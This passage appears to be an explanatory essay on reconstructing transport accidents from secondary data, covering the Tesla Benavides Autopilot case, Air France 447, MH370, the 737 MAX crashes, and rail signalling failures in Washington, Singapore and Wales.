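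In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the police still had. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that he would recommend this to someone who wanted to destroy the evidence. The two sides agreed to a joint inspection that October, and the specialists worked from a bit-for-bit copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes, greentheonly found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

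According to Electrek, the specialists also recovered the package's file name, checksum and location on Tesla's server. With these details, the plaintiffs could demand that exact file, and Tesla produced it. The server logged the package's arrival at 18:16 Pacific time, which is 21:16 in Florida. The crash happened at about 21:14, so the two clocks agree once the time zones are converted.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, as a penalty for hiding evidence. Tesla admitted it had the data all along but called its failure to find it an honest mistake. It said it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods of the plaintiffs' consultant. Bloom found Tesla negligent in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), but saw too little evidence that it had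 deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

Both sides used the recovered data at the trial in July 2025. The specialists' video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him.

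Both sides accepted that Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before the impact, but the car logged no reason. Detecting the Tahoe may have caused the shutdown, but it is uncertain which happened first. At 62 miles per hour, detection at 170 feet would have come 1.9 seconds before impact, and an error of just over 20 feet in that distance would reverse the order. The data also didn't settle whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the car's emergency braking, which the two sides disputed.

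In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict came more than six years after the crash and nine months after the specialists recovered the data.

In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had turned the jury against it. Bloom had ruled that the company's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed a guilty conscience. Tesla has a reasonable point that what it did with a file after the crash is weak evidence of whether the car was defective. Bloom nevertheless upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

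In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page about its brief supporting Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

### Who should read the data

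Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Logs can reveal where someone has travelled, and the video shows passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. Hoque and Hasan propose encrypting logs so that only law enforcement can read them, partly because the logs could expose a company's algorithms and sensors to rivals or attackers.

Outsiders can also misread data. The plaintiffs' engineer in the Benavides case found a map entry that put the road in a "restricted Autosteer zone" (Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that steers). He argued that the car should have issued a warning or switched Autopilot off. But Autopilot already limited its speed on such roads, so the entry may have existed only to trigger that limit. Tesla's engineers would know what the entry was for, but they would also have an interest in the answer.

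Secrecy and privacy are good reasons to restrict what investigators may publish, but weaker reasons to restrict what they may see, because a court or safety authority can order everyone to keep the data confidential. The risk that people will misread the data is a reason to hand over the data map, since they make more mistakes without it. Tesla's own copy of the snapshot offered an easy way to test the methods it complained were untested.

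Aviation has a workable arrangement in which airlines must keep the documents needed to decode their flight data recorders, and the manufacturer's specialists help interpret the data under the investigator's control. For cars, United Nations rules that took effect in 2021 require some automated driving systems to record when they were on and when they asked the driver to take over. Those rules don't apply in the United States, where companies report crashes to the regulator but can black out much of the detail.

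Investigators may soon be unable to rely on outside specialists. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

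## Reconstructing flights when the recorders are missing or incomplete

An airliner's recorders may lie on the seabed for years, and sometimes nobody finds them. Investigators then have to work with data collected for other purposes, such as maintenance messages or the signals that keep a satellite connection open. They can use this data to answer some questions about a flight very well, but others not at all.

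### Air France 447: 24 maintenance messages

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, disappeared over the Atlantic in the early hours of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, led the investigation. Its case page, *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France*, lists one position report and 24 maintenance messages between 02:10 and 02:15 UTC. According to the BEA, the flight had sent only two earlier maintenance messages, both about the configuration of a toilet. Airliners send these messages so that mechanics at the destination can prepare for repairs.

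Within a week the BEA announced that the messages showed inconsistent speed measurements. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, and ice crystals can block them. When the A330's computers received conflicting speeds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. Both changes also generated messages. Investigators therefore soon had a likely trigger for the emergency, and Air France replaced the probes on its A330s that month.

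AVweb's *Air France 447 Investigation Interim Report* describes compression damage to floating debris, which indicated that the aircraft had hit the sea intact and nearly level, while falling fast.

Investigators could not tell from the messages how blocked probes had led to a crash. Other A330 crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude and landed safely. The maintenance messages reported faults that computers had detected, but they didn't include the aircraft's altitude, the position of the pilots' controls or anything the pilots said. They gave times only to the minute, so the order of some faults was uncertain. Flying magazine noted that the BEA's first interim report, in July 2009, stated no probable cause.

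The recorders filled this gap when a recovery team brought them up in May 2011. After the autopilot disconnected, one of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning the air no longer flowed smoothly over the wings and they lost much of their lift. It then fell for more than three minutes, and the crew never recognised the stall. The BEA published this sequence of events on 27 May 2011, almost two years after the crash. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus* (2012), published on 5 July 2012, gave its conclusions on the cause. Flying's *The Final Chapter* summarised these conclusions, which nobody could have reached from the messages, as a complicated series of events, nearly all connected with the crew's training and expectations.

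### A map of where the wreck might be

The maintenance messages helped to limit the search. The last one arrived at 02:14:26, and the BEA used the absence of later messages to calculate that the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) of its last reported position. The search area still covered about 17,000 square kilometres of ocean, some of it 14,000 feet deep.

Each recorder had a beacon that should have sent out sound pulses underwater. Two ships listened for them for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches that August and in April and May 2010 also failed. The second began in a rectangle that oceanographers had chosen by calculating where the debris had drifted from. In July 2010 the BEA asked the American company Metron to combine all the evidence. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe their analysis in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF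 447*.

They started with 75,000 possible positions of the wreck inside the circle, drawn from a mixture of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Where it puts the wreck | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere in the circle, with equal probability | 0.35 |
| Earlier accidents | Near the last reported position, as in nine earlier losses of control at cruising height | 0.35 |
| Reverse drift | Where winds and currents could have carried the recovered bodies from | 0.30 |

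The weights were judgements, which the team discussed with the BEA's analysts, and they matter because the scenarios differ so much. The uniform scenario gives a 25 per cent chance that the wreck is within 20 nautical miles of the centre, while the one based on earlier accidents gives about 96 per cent. Stone and colleagues later thought they should have averaged these two maps and multiplied the result by the drift map. That makes sense, since the bodies drifted whatever had happened to the aircraft, so their positions were evidence about the other two scenarios rather than a third scenario.

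Next, the team reduced the weight of every point that an earlier search had covered, using Bayes' rule with the failed search as the evidence:

new weight = old weight × (1 − probability of detection) ÷ the sum of these products over all points

They estimated that sonar would detect a debris field with a probability of 0.9, so a failed sonar search cut a point's weight to a tenth before rescaling. They trusted the first six days of air searches much less, when nobody had seen any debris. They thought a working search was very unlikely to have missed everything, so they allowed a 70 per cent chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

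The beacon search was the hardest to assess. A ship passing within 1,730 metres should have detected a working beacon with a probability of 0.9, and based on earlier crashes, each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the impact. The chance of detecting at least one of the two beacons was 0.92 if they survived or failed independently, but only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if they either both survived or both failed. The team gave the second case three times as much weight as the first, for a combined estimate of 0.77.

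To see how much this number matters in a simplified case, suppose the wreck is equally likely to be in zone A, where the ships listened for beacons, or zone B, where the sonar searched.

| Stage | Probability of zone A, if the beacons may have worked | Probability of zone A, if both were dead |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ships hear nothing in zone A | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sonar finds nothing in zone B | 0.70 | 0.91 |

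Failing to detect the beacons in zone A is a reason to concentrate on zone B only if the beacons were working. If they were dead, the wreckage could still be in zone A, which becomes the obvious place to look once sonar has found nothing elsewhere.

Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to produce a second map, which assumed that neither had worked. The BEA began its 2011 search near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after about a week. It lay in a high-probability part of the second map, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last reported position. The ships had passed within range of the wreck in 2009. A recovered beacon made no sound when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery.

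The main map also allowed for dead beacons, but it probably gave that possibility too little weight in places that ships had passed more than once. The team multiplied a point's weight by 0.23 for every pass within range, which leaves 0.05 after two passes. But the team put the chance that both beacons were dead at 0.16, and dead beacons stay silent however many ships pass, so the factor should never have fallen below 0.16. The team's preferred remedy, calculating the state of the beacons and the position of the wreck together, would avoid this problem.

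In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), Welsh observed that searchers would never have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area that ships had already covered. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) agrees that the ships had covered this area and says they would very likely have heard the beacons if the beacons had been working.

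Stone and colleagues believe that planning the 2010 search this way could have saved up to a year. They have an interest in saying so, and a simple rule of starting at the last reported position and working outwards would also have led to the wreck. But the map gave people who believed the search by ship had already ruled out the centre the reason they needed to search there again.

### MH370: distance from a time delay

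Malaysia Airlines flight 370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing early on 8 March 2014, local time. It vanished from air traffic control radar about 40 minutes after takeoff. Military radar tracked it back across Malaysia and out to the north-west until 18:22 UTC. After that, the only evidence of its movements was a few signals between the aircraft's satellite terminal and a ground station in Perth, Australia.

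In *The Search for MH370*, Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues (2014) explain how their employer, the satellite operator Inmarsat, worked out a route from signals that contained no position. If a terminal had been silent for an hour, the network sent it a message to check that it was still connected, and the terminal replied. The ground station logged the difference between when each reply arrived and when it was expected. After the loss of Air France 447, Inmarsat had started storing this measurement, called the burst timing offset, to help locate aircraft.

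The network's message travels from Perth up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the reply returns the same way. The signal therefore covers both distances twice:

timing offset = 2 × (aircraft-to-satellite distance + satellite-to-ground distance) ÷ speed of light + fixed delay

To find the fixed delay, Inmarsat used 17 signals from the half-hour before takeoff, when the aircraft's position was known. The average delay was −495,679 microseconds. It is negative because the station measures how late a reply arrives relative to the expected time, rather than the signal's total travel time.

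The reply at 00:11 UTC had an offset of 18,040 microseconds. Subtracting the fixed delay gives 513,719 microseconds, in which light travels about 154,000 kilometres. Half of that is 77,000 kilometres. The satellite was 39,200 kilometres from Perth at the time, which leaves about 37,800 kilometres between the satellite and the aircraft.

Light travels 15 kilometres in 50 microseconds. Because the signal makes the journey twice, a timing error of 50 microseconds changes the calculated distance between the aircraft and the satellite by half that, or 7.5 kilometres. The error on the ground is larger because the signal comes down at a slant. At 00:11, when the satellite was about 40 degrees above the horizon, an error of 7.5 kilometres in the distance to the satellite corresponded to about 10 kilometres across the Earth's surface. In the tests before takeoff, the largest error in the distance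 to the satellite was just under 9 kilometres.

That is remarkably precise for a system not designed to find aircraft, but it gives only the aircraft's distance from the satellite. All the places on Earth at a given distance from the satellite form a ring around the spot directly beneath it, and the timing can't show where on the ring the aircraft was. Investigators could discard the parts of each ring that the aircraft couldn't have reached, leaving arcs. A possible route had to cross every arc at the right time, at a speed that a 777 can fly. Routes north towards Kazakhstan and south into the Indian Ocean both met these conditions, as did some that went round in circles.

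The seventh and last arc came from a different type of signal. At 00:19 the terminal sent a new log-on request, probably because the engines had run out of fuel and the power had briefly failed. Records from the terminal's earlier flights showed that these requests arrived 4,600 microseconds later than ordinary replies. Without correcting for this delay, the investigators would have put the aircraft almost 700 kilometres too far from the satellite.

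### What the frequency added

The ground station also logged each signal's frequency. A radio signal's frequency rises when the transmitter and receiver move towards each other and falls when they move apart, an effect known as the Doppler shift. An aircraft's terminal corrects for the aircraft's movement, but it calculates the correction as if the satellite were stationary over the equator. This satellite moved north and south every day, so the correction was slightly wrong, and the error depended on the aircraft's position and direction of flight.

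Ashton and colleagues could not calculate a route directly from the frequencies, so they calculated the frequencies a candidate route would have produced and compared them with the measurements. A southern route fitted much better than a northern one. The Malaysian authorities published this result on 25 March 2014, 17 days after the aircraft disappeared.

The engineers then found two sources of error in the equipment. The software in Perth that compensated for the satellite's movement could not handle a station south of the equator, so the station's settings gave it a northern latitude. The satellite also passed through the Earth's shadow during the flight, which cooled its oscillator and shifted the frequency. Inmarsat could correct for both errors because it had separate measurements of a reference signal sent through the same satellite.

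After these corrections, predictions for flights with known routes agreed with the measurements to within about 7 hertz. For a single reading, 7 hertz corresponds to an uncertainty of 28 degrees in heading or 9 degrees (about 1,000 kilometres) in latitude. Combining several readings reduces the uncertainty but does not identify a single route. Ashton and colleagues give an example route that ends at 34.7 degrees south and matches the five hourly readings to within 3 hertz, but they stress that it is no more valid than many others.

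Australia led the search in the southern Indian Ocean, and its defence scientists turned the readings into a probability map. *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (Davey, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) describes how they simulated many flights from the last radar position, with varying speeds, headings and turns, and gave more weight to those that fitted the signals. They tested the method on six flights with known routes, using ten different selections of signals from each. In all 60 tests, the aircraft's true position lay inside the region to which the method assigned an 85 per cent probability. With perfect calibration, this would have happened in about 51 tests, so the method slightly overstated the uncertainty. *Bayesian Methods* defends this on the grounds that the model deliberately allowed for more manoeuvres than an ordinary airliner makes.

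### Searching along the seventh arc

*The Seventh Arc*, a page by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, puts the possible end of the flight between 20 and 40 degrees south. The bureau considered the aircraft unlikely to be more than 51 kilometres west of the arc or 46 kilometres east of it. A strip that wide and at least 2,200 kilometres long covers more than 200,000 square kilometres.

How far the aircraft could have travelled from the arc depends on how it came down. Ashton and colleagues disregarded the last frequency reading because the terminal had just restarted. A later analysis, *MH370 Burst Frequency Offset Analysis and Implications on Descent Rate at End-of-Flight* (2017), concluded that the last two readings, eight seconds apart, suggested a rapid and accelerating descent. If so, the aircraft probably hit the sea close to the arc, though a pilot could in principle have levelled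 off after the last signal.

The first underwater search covered about 120,000 square kilometres and ended in January 2017 without finding the wreck. By then, debris had washed up on islands in the Indian Ocean and on the coast of East Africa. ATSB's *Operational Search for MH370* (2017) combined the drift of this debris with the satellite data and the areas already searched, and said the aircraft's location was better understood than ever. That may have been true, because an unsuccessful search rules out some locations, but a 2018 search by the company Ocean Infinity also found nothing.

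Ocean Infinity resumed its search for flight MH370 in 2025, under an agreement that pays it $70 million only if it finds wreckage. It searched from 25 to 28 March 2025 and from 31 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). In those 28 days it surveyed 7,571 square kilometres, and Malaysian investigators said it found nothing that confirmed the aircraft's location, according to the news agency Bernama. Its chief executive said the company had by then mapped more than 140,000 square kilometres of seabed since 2018 (Bernama, *MH370*, 2026).

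In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract by a year so the company could search the remaining 7,429 square kilometres (ABC News, *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive*, 2026). The search resumed on 6 December 2026 and will take up to 60 days, with interruptions (ABC News, *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years*, 2026). At the earlier average of 270 square kilometres a day, searching that area would take about 28 days.

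The satellite data shows that the aircraft kept flying for hours after it left radar coverage, that it turned south, and that its flight ended near the seventh arc. The data does not show who was flying, whether anyone was conscious, or why the aircraft turned back. In July 2018 Malaysia's investigators reported that they could not determine the cause, and they probably never will without the recorders or the main wreckage.

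### The two 737 MAX crashes

Investigators had the recorders from the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. After the second crash, regulators had to decide whether it was a repeat of the first before anyone had read the second aircraft's recorders.

The 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

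Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later, and Indonesia published a preliminary report on 28 November. The left sensor had read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots had repeatedly brought it back up until they lost control. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had experienced the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

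Investigators used the flight data to establish the sequence of events within a month, but the data could not show why the sensor was wrong or what the pilots had understood. Searchers did not find the voice recorder until January 2019. In their final report, on 25 October 2019, Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had set the sensor incorrectly and that the mechanics who fitted it had probably not tested it properly. They also criticised Boeing for relying on a single sensor and for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

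By then a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, had crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that the European regulator and at least 42 other countries had also grounded it before the United States did on 13 March.

The FAA based its decision on two pieces of evidence, according to its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). One was a refined track of the aircraft, from satellites that pick up the positions aircraft broadcast. The other was wreckage that showed the aircraft's "configuration just after takeoff". The order did not name the part, but news reports that week identified it as the jackscrew, a threaded rod that tilts the horizontal tail. The position of the nut on the rod shows the angle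 of the tail, which was set to push the nose down.

The track showed the aircraft climbing and dipping much as the Lion Air flight had. AOPA's *Pilots offer insights on Boeing 737 crashes* reports that officials said the track showed the pilots trying to stop the descent. That claim goes too far, because a track gives position and height but not what the pilots were trying to do. Other control faults, or false speed readings, could have produced a similar path.

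The jackscrew made the comparison much stronger, because pilots who have just taken off have little reason to set the tail so far nose-down, whereas MCAS would do so. The two pieces of evidence also came from separate sources, so an error in one would not have affected the other. But investigators could not tell from the jackscrew whether MCAS or a pilot had moved the tail, or whether a sensor had failed.

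The grounding came three days after the crash, and a French laboratory had downloaded both recorders by 17 March. Ethiopia's preliminary report gave the sequence of events on 4 April, 25 days after the crash. It confirmed that one sensor had given a false angle and that the aircraft had automatically moved the tail to push the nose down. The final report, which stated a cause, appeared in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. American and French investigators disputed parts of it, including how little it said about the crew's performance.

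### Acting before the evidence is complete

The FAA resisted grounding the 737 Max while one country after another did so, according to the Associated Press's *FAA relents, says it grounded 737 Max jets based on new data* (2019). There is a reasonable case for waiting. Two crashes of a new model within five months could be a coincidence, and on 10 March nobody outside the investigation knew of a physical link between them. A regulator that grounds aircraft whenever the public is frightened will sometimes strand passengers and cost airlines a lot of money needlessly. Airlines and pilots may also come to take its orders less seriously.

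But the risk of waiting can also be roughly estimated. The crashes were 132 days apart. If they had a common cause, and the world's airlines had kept flying the 737 MAX, another might have followed after a similar interval. Waiting four more days for the recorders would then have meant a 3 per cent chance of a third crash, with perhaps 170 deaths. Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and nobody knew in advance that the recorders would be readable so soon. If they had been badly damaged, the wait could have been far longer.

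A grounding is also easy to reverse. If the recorders had shown that a bomb destroyed the Ethiopian aircraft, the FAA could have lifted its order within days. By the time the FAA acted, its order affected only the U.S. part of the fleet, which was 72 aircraft at three airlines, according to GeekWire's *Canada grounds Boeing 737 MAX jets* (2019).

Grounding an aircraft should therefore require less evidence than stating a cause. The FAA observed this difference by referring to "the possibility of a shared cause" and calling for further investigation. The countries that grounded the aircraft first had less evidence, but their decision was still defensible because the Lion Air data had already revealed a mechanism that could cause other aircraft of the same model to crash.

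The more harmful delay came after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA knew about that mechanism by November 2018 but relied on their warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, which Congress made public a year later, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had judged that the warning would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime. That judgement looks worse in hindsight, but the flight data already showed a crew failing to cope with the fault. The U.S. grounding lasted until November 2020.

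### Simulating the missing part of a flight

Davey and colleagues' map is an example of a wider method, in which investigators use simulation to fill a gap between known points. They need a physical model of the vehicle that includes factors such as its weight, drag and thrust. They run the model from the last known point before the gap, varying everything they don't know, such as the wind or the position of the controls. They keep every combination that takes the simulated vehicle through the later known points.

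Suppose a fixed-wing drone stops sending data, keeps moving at a constant speed and hits the ground 90 seconds later. A camera 1,000 metres further along its path shows it passing 30 seconds after the last signal, so its ground speed was 33.3 metres a second. The wind was between a headwind of 5 metres a second and a tailwind of 5 metres a second, and the drone stalls if its airspeed falls below 30 metres a second.

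| Wind | Speed through the air that fits | Distance travelled in 90 seconds | Below stalling speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s tailwind | 28.3 m/s | 3,000 m | Yes |
| None | 33.3 m/s | 3,000 m | No |
| 5 m/s headwind | 38.3 m/s | 3,000 m | No |

All three flights match the camera and end in the same place, so the investigators can be confident about where to look for the wreck. They can't yet say whether the drone stalled. If they had published only the middle row, readers would have concluded that it hadn't. Reporting all three flights also shows that the next measurement to look for is the wind, which a nearby weather station might have recorded.

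A model with many adjustable values can fit a few data points well and still be wrong. Investigators can guard against this by testing the method on journeys whose outcome they know, as Davey and colleagues did, or by holding back a known point as a test, as they do when correcting clocks. They also need to use the model only in conditions for which engineers have tested it. Airbus's model of the A330 could reproduce the flight of Air France 447 only until about the time it stalled, because no test flight had explored the conditions that followed. The model still showed that the aircraft climbed mainly because of the pilot's control inputs, not the storm.

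Investigators sometimes also put pilots in a simulator to see whether a crew could have saved the aircraft. These pilots usually know that something is about to go wrong, and often what it is, so their success is weak evidence that the original crew should have managed. Failure despite that warning is more informative. According to AVweb's account of the interim report, the conditions that the Air France crew faced were extremely difficult to handle even in a simulator.

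Recorder data is missing for four minutes of Jeju Air 2216. A simulation of those minutes could estimate how much thrust the right engine must have produced for the aircraft to get back to the runway.

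## Rail investigations: automatic trains and signalling computers

A train stays on its track, so its distance along the track from a fixed point gives its position. Many trains carry a recorder for speed and braking. Even if it fails, investigators can roughly trace the train's movements from signalling equipment, which logs when a train enters and leaves each section of the line. Station cameras also show which train was at a platform and when.

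Because these records come from different equipment, investigators can check one against another, but they still need to know where the information in each record came from. Before accidents in Washington and Yokohama and a near miss in Wales, control systems displayed or logged false information about trains as fact.

### Washington Metro: a train that the signals could not detect

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), nine people died, including the moving train's operator. The moving train was of the oldest type in the fleet and had no recorder. The stopped train had nine recording devices, but only four held data from the accident. The best record came from a computer in the control centre,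 which had collected the state of every track section once a second.

The Metro detected its trains with track circuits. At one end of a section, a transmitter feeds a coded signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end picks it up. While the signal arrives, it keeps a relay (an electrically operated switch) energized, and the system treats the section as clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay de-energizes, and the system treats the section as occupied.

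This design normally fails safely. A broken wire or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, which stops trains needlessly but doesn't cause a collision. The dangerous failure is a false signal that holds the relay up while a train is on the track.

Near Fort Totten, the false signal came from the transmitter's amplifier, which was producing unwanted pulses known as parasitic oscillation. The pulses travelled to the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The coded signal triggered the pulses, so they were synchronized with it and the receiver accepted them as genuine.

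The system sent speed commands only to sections it registered as occupied. A train it couldn't detect therefore received no command, and its permitted speed fell to zero. For five days, almost every train had lost its commands in this 738-foot section, coasted into the next one and continued normally. No operator is known to have reported the problem.

On 22 June one train entered the faulty section at about 25 miles per hour, although the system allowed 45, because its operator was following another train closely. At the same rate of braking, a train travelling at 45 needs more than three times the distance to stop. The slower train stopped entirely inside the section. The train behind it had also stopped, but the system now registered the track ahead as clear and commanded it to accelerate to 55.

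Investigators found their first clue in the equipment room at Fort Totten, where the section's relay was up, indicating clear track, although the two wrecked trains were still standing on it. To test the circuit, they laid a 0.06-ohm resistance across the rails to imitate an axle. Five neighbouring sections detected the resistance at every position tested. The faulty section detected it at the transmitter's end, missed it in the middle and detected it intermittently at the receiver's end.

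The investigators then had to find where the false signal came from. By July, the two companies that made the signalling equipment were helping them, according to METRO Magazine's *Metro crash update* (2009). The magazine also reported that two replacement modules behaved much like the originals, while a second pair did not. Accidental damage to one module was therefore an unlikely explanation, and the results suggested a weakness in that type of module.

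Five days before the collision, a crew had replaced a part of the track circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. In the NTSB's tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60. That explains why the fault appeared when it did. A test could easily have missed the fault, because a technician who turned the power up slightly while looking for it would have made it disappear.

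To make up for the missing recorder, investigators simulated the moving train from the speed commands, its known acceleration and braking, and the times it entered and left each section. They had calculated an impact speed of 49 miles per hour from the damage, and they chose the collision time that best matched it. They also positioned two similar trains on the curve and found that the operator would have had a full view of the stopped train from only 470 feet away. If she had braked at that instant, she would still have hit it at about 24 miles per hour. The emergency brake button was pressed in, so she had evidently tried to stop.

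The transit authority had come close to finding the fault four years earlier. In June 2005, near Rosslyn station, two operators braked by hand to avoid hitting trains that the system had failed to detect. The second estimated that he had stopped about 20 feet short. Engineers suspected a short circuit between two cables, but when they cut a tie holding them together, the track circuit began working and they could no longer test the idea. They replaced every component, which fixed the problem but did not reveal its cause.

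One engineer kept the old modules in his office. His analyser could only measure frequencies up to 100 kilohertz, too low to show the oscillation that investigators found when they tested the modules with better equipment in August 2009. It was the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

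After the Rosslyn incident, the authority introduced a stricter test, with a resistance in the middle of the track section, and wrote software to search its logs for undetected trains. But none of the technicians interviewed by investigators knew about the stricter test, and a manager found no records that anyone had run the software monthly, as recommended. The control system raised about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week and deleted unanswered ones after a minute.

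The board publicly described the false signal on 22 September, three months after the collision, according to Progressive Railroading's *NTSB addresses concerns about audio-frequency track circuit failures* (2009). On 27 July 2010 it adopted its findings on the cause, blaming both the faulty modules and the authority's failure to make the stricter test routine. Either finding alone would have been incomplete, because even someone who knew nothing about parasitic oscillation would have found the fault by running the Rosslyn test.

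### Singapore's Circle Line: a moving source of interference

From August 2016, trains on Singapore's driverless Circle Line kept losing their signal and making emergency stops. The operator, SMRT, and the Land Transport Authority had worked out that some kind of interference was the cause, but the incidents seemed random, according to the Civil Service College's *Data Science in Public Policy*. London Reconnections' *From Rail to Road* adds that engineers found nothing wrong with the affected trains or the signal transmitters.

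On 5 November the operator gave its incident list to data scientists at the Government Technology Agency (GovTech). One of them, Daniel Sim, wrote that the list included the date, time and place of each incident, along with the train's number and direction. Sorting by one of these at a time didn't help, because the incidents happened all along the line, throughout the day and to many trains.

The team then plotted time against position. On such a chart, a moving train appears as a slanted line, and the slope depends on its speed. Each type of interference would leave a different pattern:

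| Source of interference | Pattern of incidents |
|---|---|
| A faulty transmitter beside the track | Many times, one place |
| A fault affecting the whole line | One time, many places |
| Something moving along the line | Places that change steadily with time |

The incidents formed slanted rows. One train would brake, then another a little further along, as if something were passing them in the opposite direction at the speed of a train. The source never lost its own signal, so it wasn't on the list of affected trains, and inspecting those trains had revealed nothing.

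Circle Line trains take two to four minutes to travel between neighbouring stations, so the team linked incidents that happened up to four minutes apart and joined the linked pairs into chains. The chains included 189 of the 259 incidents (73 per cent).

Some incidents would fall into chains by chance. If 20 incidents were scattered at random over an 18-hour day, each would have a 13 per cent chance of being within four minutes of another. With 60 incidents, the chance would be over a third, and bunching in the rush hours would raise it further. The team had also chosen the rule after seeing the pattern, so a good fit was weaker evidence than if they had chosen it in advance. The 73 per cent figure was a good reason to look for a particular train, but it did not prove that one existed.

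The team could not identify the train from the list alone, so that night it went through station video to see which train had been passing at the times of the incidents. By early morning it suspected PV46, and the authorities ran that train the next day. GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy* reports that faults repeatedly occurred once PV46 was in operation, and that the breakdowns stopped after it was withdrawn.

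On 7 November the team compared PV46's past movements with the full list of incidents and found that the train could explain more than 95 per cent of them. A train that played no part in the incidents would also have been near some of them by chance. An end-to-end trip takes about an hour, so a train in service passes any given point about once an hour on average. If "near" means within four minutes before or after, such a train would be near for eight minutes in every 60, and so for about 13 per cent of incidents. The highest figure among dozens of such trains would be somewhat above that, but far below 95 per cent.

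The authorities announced the result on 11 November and attributed the interference to faulty signalling hardware on PV46. Hackaday's *Catching a Rogue Train with Data* (2016) asked whether the repairs had also dealt with the signalling system's susceptibility to interference. The statistics could identify the train but couldn't explain why its stray signal was able to stop so many others.

### The Cambrian line: speed limits lost in a restart

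On 20 October 2017 a driver in Wales told the signaller that his cab display was not taking account of temporary speed limits. *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), an interim report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the conversation. Since 2011 the line had used a trial system that sends drivers their speed limits and permission to proceed through a display in the cab instead of signals beside the track.

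Four trains ran without the temporary speed limits that morning, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). One approached a level crossing at 80 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 30 to give people on the crossing enough warning. A warning of 20 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour would shrink to 7.5 seconds at 80.

Nobody was hurt, and there was no wreckage to examine. The investigation depended mainly on logs and what staff had seen on their screens. *Investigating Software Failures*, a set of slides about the case, puts the start of the incident at about 23:04 the previous evening. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a summary by the track owner, Network Rail, explains that a signalling computer had restarted automatically without uploading the temporary limits, while a screen wrongly showed them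 as loaded.

The trains still received permission to proceed and a maximum speed, so the service looked normal. Modern Railways reported that the signallers had no indication of anything unusual. The missing speed limits were long-standing, which probably helped the driver notice they were gone.

A screen is useful as a check only if it shows what the trains have received. This one evidently showed information from an earlier stage, such as the limits waiting to be sent. Investigators who relied on a log of the screen would have concluded that the trains had the right limits and the drivers ignored them. The driver's report and the cab displays contradicted that conclusion.

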